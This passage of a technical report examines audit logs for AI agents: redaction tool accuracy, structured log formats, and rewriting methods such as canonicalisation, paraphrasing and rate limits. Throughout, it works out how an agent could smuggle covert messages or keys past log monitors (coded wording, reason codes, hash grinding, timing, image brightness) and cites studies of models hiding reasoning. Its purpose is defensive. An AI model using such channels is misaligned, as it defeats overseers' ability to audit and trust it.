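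On 1,000 test passages, exact markers and search patterns together found 18% of the leaks, while a language model found 93%. Patterns miss paraphrases, such as a statement that an account balance exceeds $50,000, which made up 82% of the leaks that were classified. Paraphrases probably make up a much smaller share of password leaks, since a description of a password rarely lets anyone log in.

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a sanitiser called RECONS that detects sensitive values, checks whether the recipient is allowed to receive each one, and encrypts, replaces, rewrites or deletes those that the recipient is not. They tested it on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it, and compared it with blanket redaction, which removes every value the detector finds, and with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft.

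| Method | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

Without a sanitiser, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures remained. RECONS removed about as many of these as blanket redaction did and kept far more of the authorised ones. But the figures for authorised disclosures come from only 303 cases in ten scenarios. The paper also reports that a system with no sanitiser kept 0% of the authorised disclosures, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, because such a system changes nothing.

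The last row suggests that RECONS beat blanket redaction mainly because it used information about which fields were permitted, and that information about the recipient added little. In logs, recipient information added nothing, because a log entry does not name its future readers and RECONS had to use the fixed list. RECONS left 19.8% of the unauthorised disclosures in logs, more than the 17.4% left by blanket redaction.

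Detection was the main weakness. Of the remaining disclosures, 95.5% involved values that the detector had never flagged, so better rules about recipients or replacements could not have prevented them. RECONS missed 55.7% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, but only 23.3% of values with a fixed format. Some gaps are easy to close. During development, one new rule raised the share of local phone numbers found from 20% to 99%, but nobody can write a similar rule for legal strategies.

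### Accuracy of secret scanners

Many redactors use the same kind of search patterns as secret scanners, which developers run on source code. Researchers measure a scanner's accuracy by its precision, the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and its recall, the share of real secrets it finds.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 secrets. Five had a precision below 7%. The table shows results for three well-known scanners, counting a secret as found if the scanner reported it at least once in the repository.

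| Scanner | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, passwords | Recall, database and server addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 85% | 41% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 17% | 98% |
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% | 23% | 67% |

The best tool for passwords was the worst of these three for database addresses, which often include a password. Only 60 of the distinct secrets were passwords, so the password rates are rough. The recall figures in general may also be too high, because the test collection includes only secrets that matched at least one of 761 search patterns.

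Database passwords are especially hard to find. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that the same nine tools each found fewer than 41% of 2,114 database secrets. Some of the tools rejected values because their entropy was too low, and they could reject plum-Harbor-42 for the same reason. The paper's own tool found 90% by tracing which values a program passes to its database functions. This method needs the program's source code, which a log usually doesn't include.

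In a newer comparison, *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated 400 credentials of ten types. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of them, depending on how realistic one type of token was, and TruffleHog found 60%. Mishra's own scanner found them all. Each tool found either every example of a type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations per tool, and Mishra does not use it to rank them.

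Detection depended heavily on the text around a credential. Gitleaks missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand came right after the credential. An ampersand often follows a key in a web address, and agents' tool calls contain many web addresses. Grafana took its patterns from Gitleaks, so they may share this flaw. TruffleHog found 67% of the credentials when each was alone in a file, but all of them when a file contained several. A redactor that passes TruffleHog one log field at a time could therefore miss more credentials.

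Language models are not clearly better than conventional tools at judging whether a string is a real secret. In *Argus* (2025), GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, while the conventional tools ranged from 54% to 69%. The models and tools tested are now old, and newer models may do better.

### Accuracy on personal data

Language models outperform pattern matching by a wider margin on personal data. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2% of partially mentioned items, such as incomplete identifiers.

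Presidio also raises many false alarms on text full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio found 75% of the personal data in tutoring sessions, but only 25% of its alerts were correct, because it flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. According to *SurrogateShield* (2026), about half of the values Presidio flagged as dates of birth were something else, because its rule matches any date. Nearly every entry in an agent's log has a timestamp, so a rule like this could remove evidence of the order of events.

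Specialised models are improving, but they have similar weaknesses. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested OpenAI's small detection model on 32 datasets and found that it was best at detecting email addresses and worst at detecting people's names. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026) presents a detector that found 95% of driver's licence numbers under one set of labels but only 60% under the dataset's original labels. Reported recall therefore depends partly on how the labels define personal data.

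### What redaction costs

When a redactor mistakes ordinary text for a secret, it removes evidence. If it redacts the table name daily_totals, for example, an auditor can't find out why a sales report failed. Grafana permanently redacts requests to the model and stores no link to the original values. A company can keep an encrypted original for investigators, but someone then has to guard that copy because it still contains the secret.

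Redaction can also make a log seem safer than it is. Suppose a redactor finds each copy of the password with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all four is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

When a log repeats the chat history and so holds eight copies of the password, the chance of redacting all of them falls to 43%, and an attacker needs only one. If the company then shares the log more widely because it is "redacted", the password may be at greater risk than in a raw log that few people can open.

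The redactor has to process every secret in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. If it uses a language model run by another company, that company receives the unredacted text. Running the model in-house avoids this. OpenAI (2026) describes its Privacy Filter as a compact model that is easy to inspect and adapt, and expects it to be most useful as one part of a larger privacy system.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

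A company can avoid much of this work by never giving the agent the password. In the sales report example, a tool could read the password from a protected store, log in to the database and run the report. The agent would only call the tool and never receive the password, so its reasoning text and commands could not contain it.

The password still reaches the agent if the tool prints its settings when the job fails. Chen and colleagues point out that existing detectors are designed for secrets in source code and do not cover credentials in printed output. An agent can also misuse the tool without knowing the password, for example by running the job when nobody has asked for it.

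*SlotGuard* instead describes software on the user's computer that replaces each secret with a synthetic value in the same format before the text reaches the model. The software restores the real value only when it is needed on that computer. In controlled tests, none of 852 planted credentials leaked, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as with the original text. With generic redaction, success fell to 2.5%, presumably because the agents lost details they needed. The software can replace only the secrets it recognises.

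Neither approach works if the agent has to reason about the sensitive information. An agent that schedules medical appointments may not need a patient's diagnosis, but an agent that checks for dangerous drug combinations does.

Companies can also make leaked credentials useless. If the database password had expired when the job ended, the four copies in the trace would be harmless. The company has to revoke longer-lasting credentials quickly once it finds a leak. *pleno dlp@v0.62.0* describes a scanner that checks whether a key still works and can revoke certain GitHub, GitLab, Slack, AWS and Stripe keys with a single command.

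Revoking a leaked key disables even the copies that the company can't reach to redact, such as those a thief holds. But this helps only if someone notices the leak before an attacker uses the key. It also doesn't help with personal data, such as a diagnosis, which nobody can revoke.

### Why hidden messages survive

Redaction removes only what the redactor recognises as sensitive, so it misses a code in which an agent writes "fails" to mean yes and "is failing" to mean no. A stricter detector would not help, because each sentence is true and, on its own, harmless.

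Redaction can itself create a small channel. Some redactors use a different marker for each type of secret, so an agent could choose which marker appears in the log by writing a fake secret of that type, such as a GitHub or Slack token. With 16 types of marker, each fake secret would carry 4 bits to a reader of the redacted log. Using the same marker for every type removes this choice, but the agent can still decide whether and where to write a fake secret. To limit hidden messages, a company has to either restrict how the agent writes the record or rewrite the record afterwards.

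## Log formats and rewriting: limiting what a record can carry

A company can limit what a log carries before the agent writes anything by giving the agent fewer free-form fields. A field that accepts only the names of ten tools can't hold a password, and an agent that doesn't write a summary can't hide a code in the summary's wording. But the log then holds less evidence, so some designs store the full text separately, where few people can open it.

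### The sales report as a structured record

The table shows the trace of the failed sales report after such a redesign. Each free-form field is now either a choice from a fixed list or a reference, which is a number that points to the full text in a restricted store.

| Field | Content | Filled in by | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID, agent ID, start time | 7f3a0c91, agent-12, 1 December 2026, 08:14:07 | Logging software | Fixed formats |
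| Task | nightly_sales_report | Logging software | Registered jobs |
| Prompt | Store item 5101 | Logging software | Reference |
| Step 1, tool | read_file | Agent | 10 tools |
| Step 1, target | report_config | Agent | 50 registered files and jobs |
| Step 1, reason | find_settings | Agent | 8 codes |
| Step 1, result | ok | Logging software | ok, denied or a listed error |
| Step 1, full text | Store item 5102 | Logging software | Reference |
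| Step 2, tool | run_shell | Agent | 10 tools |
| Step 2, target | nightly_sales_report | Agent | 50 registered files and jobs |
| Step 2, reason | reproduce_fault | Agent | 8 codes |
| Step 2, account used | report | Database | Registered accounts |
| Step 2, result | undefined_table | Logging software | ok, denied or a listed error |
| Step 2, full text | Store item 5103 | Logging software | Reference |
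| Outcome | needs approval | Agent | 4 values |
| Summary | Store item 5104 | Logging software | Reference |
| Token counts | 2,300 in, 400 out | Logging software | Whole hundreds |

All four copies of plum-Harbor-42 are now in the restricted store, one in item 5102 and three in item 5103. The main log still shows that the agent ran the job by hand under the database account "report", a fact the agent's summary left out.

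This record is easier to search than the original. An investigator can list every run in which an agent used that account, whereas a free-text search would depend on how each agent described it. The entries are also easier to check, because the logging software can reject a tool name that isn't on the list, and the database's own log should show a login at the same time.

The investigator loses most of the agent's reasons. The code "reproduce_fault" records why the agent ran the job, but not whether it considered asking for permission to use the password. Even the name of the missing table is now in item 5103.

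A fixed list also lacks codes for events that its designers didn't foresee. If the configuration file had contained a note from another team about renaming the table, none of the eight codes might have fitted. The company could add the code "other", so that an investigator would know to open the full text. If agents often chose it, the company would need to revise the list.

The structured record can carry much less than free text, at least in a short run. At each step the agent chooses among 10 × 50 × 8 = 4,000 combinations, or about 12 bits. Two steps and the outcome carry 26 bits, compared with the 200 bits assumed earlier for a 200-token note. In a run of 100 steps, however, the same fields could carry about 1,200 bits, enough for nine 128-bit keys.

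An agent could not easily use all of this capacity, because it has to make the tool calls that appear in the log, and opening random files would look odd. The reason codes are easier to misuse, since no other system records why the agent acted. At 3 bits each, they could carry a 128-bit key in 43 steps.

The references can also carry hidden data, depending on how they are generated. In the example, the logging software numbers the items in order. If it used a hash of each text instead, an agent with a command line could reword its summary until the hash began with the bits it wanted to send. Setting ten bits this way would take about 1,000 attempts, which a short script could make in under a second.

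### What current software records by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives developers three options for handling a model's input and output text. The default is to record none of it. Developers can also record it in spans, which are entries that each describe one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for testing before release. For sensitive data in live systems, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, where it can have its own access rules, and putting a reference in the span. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not defined a common way to write these references.

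Tool arguments and results are also off by default. The remaining fields are less strict than those in the example, though. The operation name has eight standard values, but software may use others, and the tool name can be any string.

TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions* describes these conventions as still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* shows that they now have their own repository. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the manual for a Python library, lists settings for recording content in spans, in separate event records, in both or not at all.

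Other tools differ in whether they record content by default. NVIDIA's *content capture* describes a tool that records it only on request. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, an add-on that produces records in OpenTelemetry's format, includes prompts and completions unless the developer turns this off.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes the inputs and outputs of models and tools in its traces by default. Developers can turn this off with the setting "trace_include_sensitive_data". The SDK then still creates a span for each event but leaves the content out. In *Security*, an entry on the project's issue tracker, OpenSourceSoul proposed turning the setting off by default because developers may expose personal data or secrets without realising it.

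Turning off one setting may not keep sensitive data out of every record. In *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*, panilya reported that the setting did not reach agents that other agents called as tools. The SDK's ordinary logs have separate switches. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had found these switches still saw the data in OpenAI's online dashboard, possibly because the company's servers keep their own record.

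Secrets can also remain in error messages. According to Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace*, switching off user content in its software still leaves each error's type, message and full traceback (the steps the program was carrying out when it failed) in the trace. In the original sales report trace, the error message contained the database password, plum-Harbor-42, which would have stayed in the log. The structured version avoids this by recording only "undefined_table".

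### What the law requires

The EU AI Act pushes companies towards fuller logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

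Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Article 25 extends the principle to default settings. A company that records every prompt because its toolkit does so by default may find this hard to justify.

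Article 12 generally requires a log of events rather than complete texts, which makes the two laws easier to reconcile. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the input that led to a match. For most other high-risk systems, a structured log with a restricted store seems a reasonable way to meet both laws, if the fields contain enough to reconstruct what went wrong. The sales report agent is probably not a high-risk system, but the GDPR would still apply if its logs named customers.

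### Types of value and types of field

Experiments suggest that some kinds of information are easier to contain than others. Ogundoyin and Ikram sorted the leaks of one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in a seven-agent hierarchy by type of information. The model never forwarded social security numbers, dates of birth, phone numbers, account numbers or salaries to the added agents. It forwarded addresses in 0.9% of cases and settlement amounts in 3.7%. The rates were far higher for confidential strategies (27.6%), internal notes (36.4%) and criminal histories (63.6%).

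These figures suggest that a model may treat an account number as sensitive but repeat a story about a client because the story seems relevant to the task. They concern types of value, not types of log field, so they do not show that putting the story into a structured field would stop the leak. The paper also does not give the number of cases behind each rate, so 63.6% could be as few as seven out of 11.

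In the same study, the detector before tuning found 84% of identifiers in logs written as prose, but only 39% in tool arguments and 41% in entries written to shared memory, where each value has its own named field. A bare value probably gives a detector less context than a sentence such as "the patient's insurance number is". Naming a field may therefore make redaction harder, and it does little for privacy unless the field also restricts the values it accepts.

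### What an agent's actions reveal

A log with no free text still lists the agent's actions, which can reveal private information. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much they reveal.

Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in one protected value, which neither disclosed. The researchers described each run by 33 structural features that did not contain the value, such as the number of tool calls of a given type. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two runs in each pair apart. It was right 56.6% of the time after five turns, but exactly 50% of the time after 20 turns, the same as guessing.

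The researchers do not consider the result after five turns a leak. Their software had always generated the same member of each pair first, so the classifier may have detected that order rather than the value. They found no reliable sign that the value itself affected the agents' behaviour.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's behaviour can reveal a great deal. In the attack it studies, an attacker plants a link on a web page that the agent is likely to visit. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers several links on different topics. The agent follows the one most relevant to its task, and the site then offers narrower choices.

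In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent first chooses the link "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker learns from these choices what the agent is researching, although the agent never sends the question. A choice among four links can carry 2 bits. The attacker identified the right topic in 93.8% of the trials in which the agent responded.

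The researchers tested four agents with three models each on 500 questions from the StackExchange websites and 378 turns of personalised conversations. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true facts that the attacker found. A perfect score is 1. The average F1 was 0.89 for the topics of the StackExchange questions, counting only the 94% where the attack produced a usable path, and 0.80 for facts about users. The attack needed about six rounds of links per question. Four existing defences lowered the scores by at most 0.03, because the agent sent no sensitive text for them to block.

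The two results are compatible because the private information played different roles. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's pairs, both runs had the same task, and swapping protected values, such as 63,000 and 75,267, probably gave the agent little reason to carry it out differently. In the web study, the private information was the task itself, which determined which link was useful. The attacker also designed the choices to distinguish one topic from another, while Ogundoyin and Ikram only observed general features of completed runs.

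A structured log is likely to protect a password that doesn't affect the agent's actions, but not a user's reason for asking. If the log lists the pages an agent opened for an employee, a reader may learn about an illness or a plan to resign without seeing the conversation. Keeping the page addresses in the restricted store would help, but it would make the main log less useful for checking which pages the agent opened.

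Liang and colleagues propose a defence in which the agent downloads a fixed number of pages without regard to the user's private context, then chooses among the local copies. This cut both scores to 0.39. The choice is no longer visible to the website, but the agent's own log could still reveal it if it recorded which copy the agent read.

### Canonicalisation

If the company wants to keep free text in the main log, it can rewrite the text before anyone reads it. The simplest method is canonicalisation, which puts each record into one standard form so that choices of spacing, order or character carry no information. It removes details the legitimate reader does not need, in line with the principle of minimal requisite fidelity.

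Metere built a monitor that does this for the messages an agent sends out. It passes each text through up to ten stages, which detect suspicious content, rewrite it, or limit when and how much the agent can send. The monitor doesn't process audit logs, but most of its text stages could.

The first stage, canonicalisation, deletes invisible characters, replaces letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble, and sorts the keys in JSON records. A sender could hide data by replacing the Latin "o" in some words with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical, so that a program could read a bit from each "o". Canonicalisation removes these bits by making every "o" the same character.

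This stage, which Metere calls lossless, preserves most English prose but can lose information from some logs. Persian uses an invisible character to separate parts of words, and replacing Cyrillic letters would damage a Russian customer's name. Invisible characters may also be the evidence an investigator needs, because attackers use them to plant instructions that people cannot see. The logging software should therefore at least record how many characters it removed, and where.

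Later stages standardise spacing, repeated punctuation, and then the choice of words. One stage maps synonyms to a single term, contractions to one form, and active and passive sentences to one voice. If it also treated "fails" and "is failing" as equivalent, the two-word code in the agent's summary would disappear. These stages still take little compute, but they can change what a record means. Spacing affects the meaning of a Python program, for instance, and two English synonyms may name different tables in a database.

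Names that the agent invents need a separate rule. An agent can give a temporary file any name, so the logging software could rename such files file1, file2 and so on. If it used the same new name for a file throughout the trace, an investigator could still follow that file from step to step.

### Paraphrasing

In paraphrasing, a model restates the text in other words. This can destroy codes that no list of synonyms covers, such as an unusual order of clauses, but it requires an extra model call and may introduce errors. Metere's monitor offers it as an alternative to the synonym stage. The paraphrasing model has fixed instructions to treat the text as data and not to obey anything in it. This reduces the risk that the model will follow instructions planted in the text but, as Metere acknowledges, does not eliminate it.

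If the paraphrasing model is unavailable, the monitor lets the original through. That may be sensible for a chat message that someone is waiting for, but a log entry can usually wait, so a company would do better to hold it until the model is available again.

In an early test of paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt (*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, 2023) trained models to use coded reasoning and then paraphrased the text. Under the right conditions, even the models' best codes could carry no more than 3 bits per kilobyte afterwards. A 200-token note is a little under a kilobyte, so it would carry fewer than 3 bits instead of the 200 assumed earlier. Sending a 128-bit key would take more than 40 such notes.

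Paraphrasing worked less well in later experiments by Mathew and colleagues, where it did not fully stop models that had learned to hide messages because training rewarded it. A model trained this way can move its message from the wording to the choice of facts, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

Paraphrasing can also test for hidden reasoning. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) trained a model on paraphrased reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This did not reduce its performance, which suggests that the exact wording contained no hidden steps the model depended on. The paraphrases evidently kept the useful content, which is also encouraging for logs. But the result is little evidence about short messages to another reader, since a model could hide a password in its reasoning without needing the password to solve the problem.

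Paraphrasing works only on the prose in an audit log, because an investigator needs the exact command, file path and error code to repeat what the agent did. In many traces these make up much of the text. The company also has to trust the paraphraser. A copy of the agent's own model might recognise a hidden code and preserve it, so a different model seems safer. Metere did not measure the paraphrasing stage, because its output varies from run to run and the test had to be repeatable.

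### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how much hidden information gets through but doesn't stop all of it. Metere's monitor gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a steady rate, and deducts an estimate of how much each suspicious text could hide. Once the allowance is used up, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Limiting how much an agent can log is simple to program, but it can lose more evidence than the other methods. If the software dropped entries above the limit, an agent could use up its allowance on harmless entries and then act without leaving a record. It would be safer to send the excess entries to the restricted store and note in the main log that they exist.

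The limit also has to be very low to protect a key. Suppose the company changes a 128-bit key every 30 days and the sales report agent runs once a night. A limit of 4 bits per run would allow 120 bits to leak in a month, leaving only 256 possible keys to try. To keep 80 bits unknown, which is too many for almost anyone to search, the company would have to limit the leak to 48 bits a month. That is 1.6 bits per run, less than the 2 bits the outcome field alone can carry.

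An agent can encode bits in the pauses between its messages, so timing needs its own limit. In Metere's tests, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of this channel open, while releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it. People would notice the delays in a chat, but few would mind if a log arrived in hourly batches. The software would also have to replace the exact times in the entries with sequence numbers, which keep the order of events but make the entries harder to match with other systems' logs.

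### What Metere's test measured

To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 encoders for text, images and audio, each with a matching decoder. The encoder hid random bits, the monitor processed the result, and the decoder tried to recover the bits. If X is a hidden bit and Y the bit that the decoder returns, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = sum over all x and y of p(x,y) × log₂(p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)))

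This measure equals 1 bit if the decoder is always right and the hidden bits are evenly split between 0 and 1, and zero if the decoder's answer is unrelated to the hidden bit. Metere prefers it to a measure calculated from the decoder's accuracy, because even a useless decoder rarely scores exactly 50% in a small sample.

With its default settings, the monitor removed all the capacity to hide messages in invisible characters, look-alike letters and key order. It flagged every message hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 but let them through unchanged, because the stages that would remove them are off by default, as they can also damage legitimate text. With every tested stage active, 14 of the 15 encoders had no remaining capacity.

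The exception was an encoder that hid data in the overall brightness of images. The monitor rounds brightness to eight levels, so each image can still carry up to 3 bits. An agent that attaches screenshots to its log could use this channel.

Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, both designed the monitor and chose the encoders, so the test is not independent. A result of zero also applies only to the encoder and decoder tested. In Tailor and colleagues' experiments, the original checks missed hundreds of Gemini's hidden phrases.

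In one of the image tests, the monitor sorts several images by their hashes to stop a sender from encoding data in their order. Metere reports a remaining capacity of zero, but the sender in that test could choose only the order. A sender who can also change a few pixels could keep changing them until the hashes sort into the order it wants. For four images, this would take about 24 attempts on average. Sorting JSON keys by name does not have this weakness if the company fixes the names in advance.

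### Keeping a sealed original

Rewriting can remove a detail that an investigation depends on. If a paraphraser changes "I may not have permission" to "I have permission", the log will misrepresent what the agent wrote. To guard against this, a company can encrypt the original and store it separately. Everyday readers see only the rewritten copy, but an investigator who doubts a passage can compare the two.

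The investigator must be able to trust that nobody has altered the original in the meantime. The logging software can put a fingerprint of the original in the rewritten copy, and the fingerprint will no longer match if the original changes. With an ordinary hash, readers could test guesses about short secrets, and the agent could choose some of the hash's bits, as with the references. A keyed hash such as HMAC avoids both problems if neither the agent nor the readers have the key.

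Sealing doesn't protect the original from anyone who can open it, and the Cursor breach showed what a thief can do with an archive of full traces. Opening an item should therefore require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the company should record each request in a separate log. It should also change any password that reaches the store, as it would after any other leak.

Deletion is easier if each original has its own encryption key. When the retention period ends, the company can destroy the key, which makes every copy of that original unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody can alter. This helps the company comply with the GDPR's limit on how long personal data is kept. The company can keep the structured record longer if it contains no personal data.

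An agent might still hide a message in the sealed original for the investigator who opens it, or for a model that helps the investigator read it. A company can reduce this risk by giving the model only the rewritten copy and letting only a person read the original. That person would probably miss a code in the wording, but could do little with the message without knowing the code.
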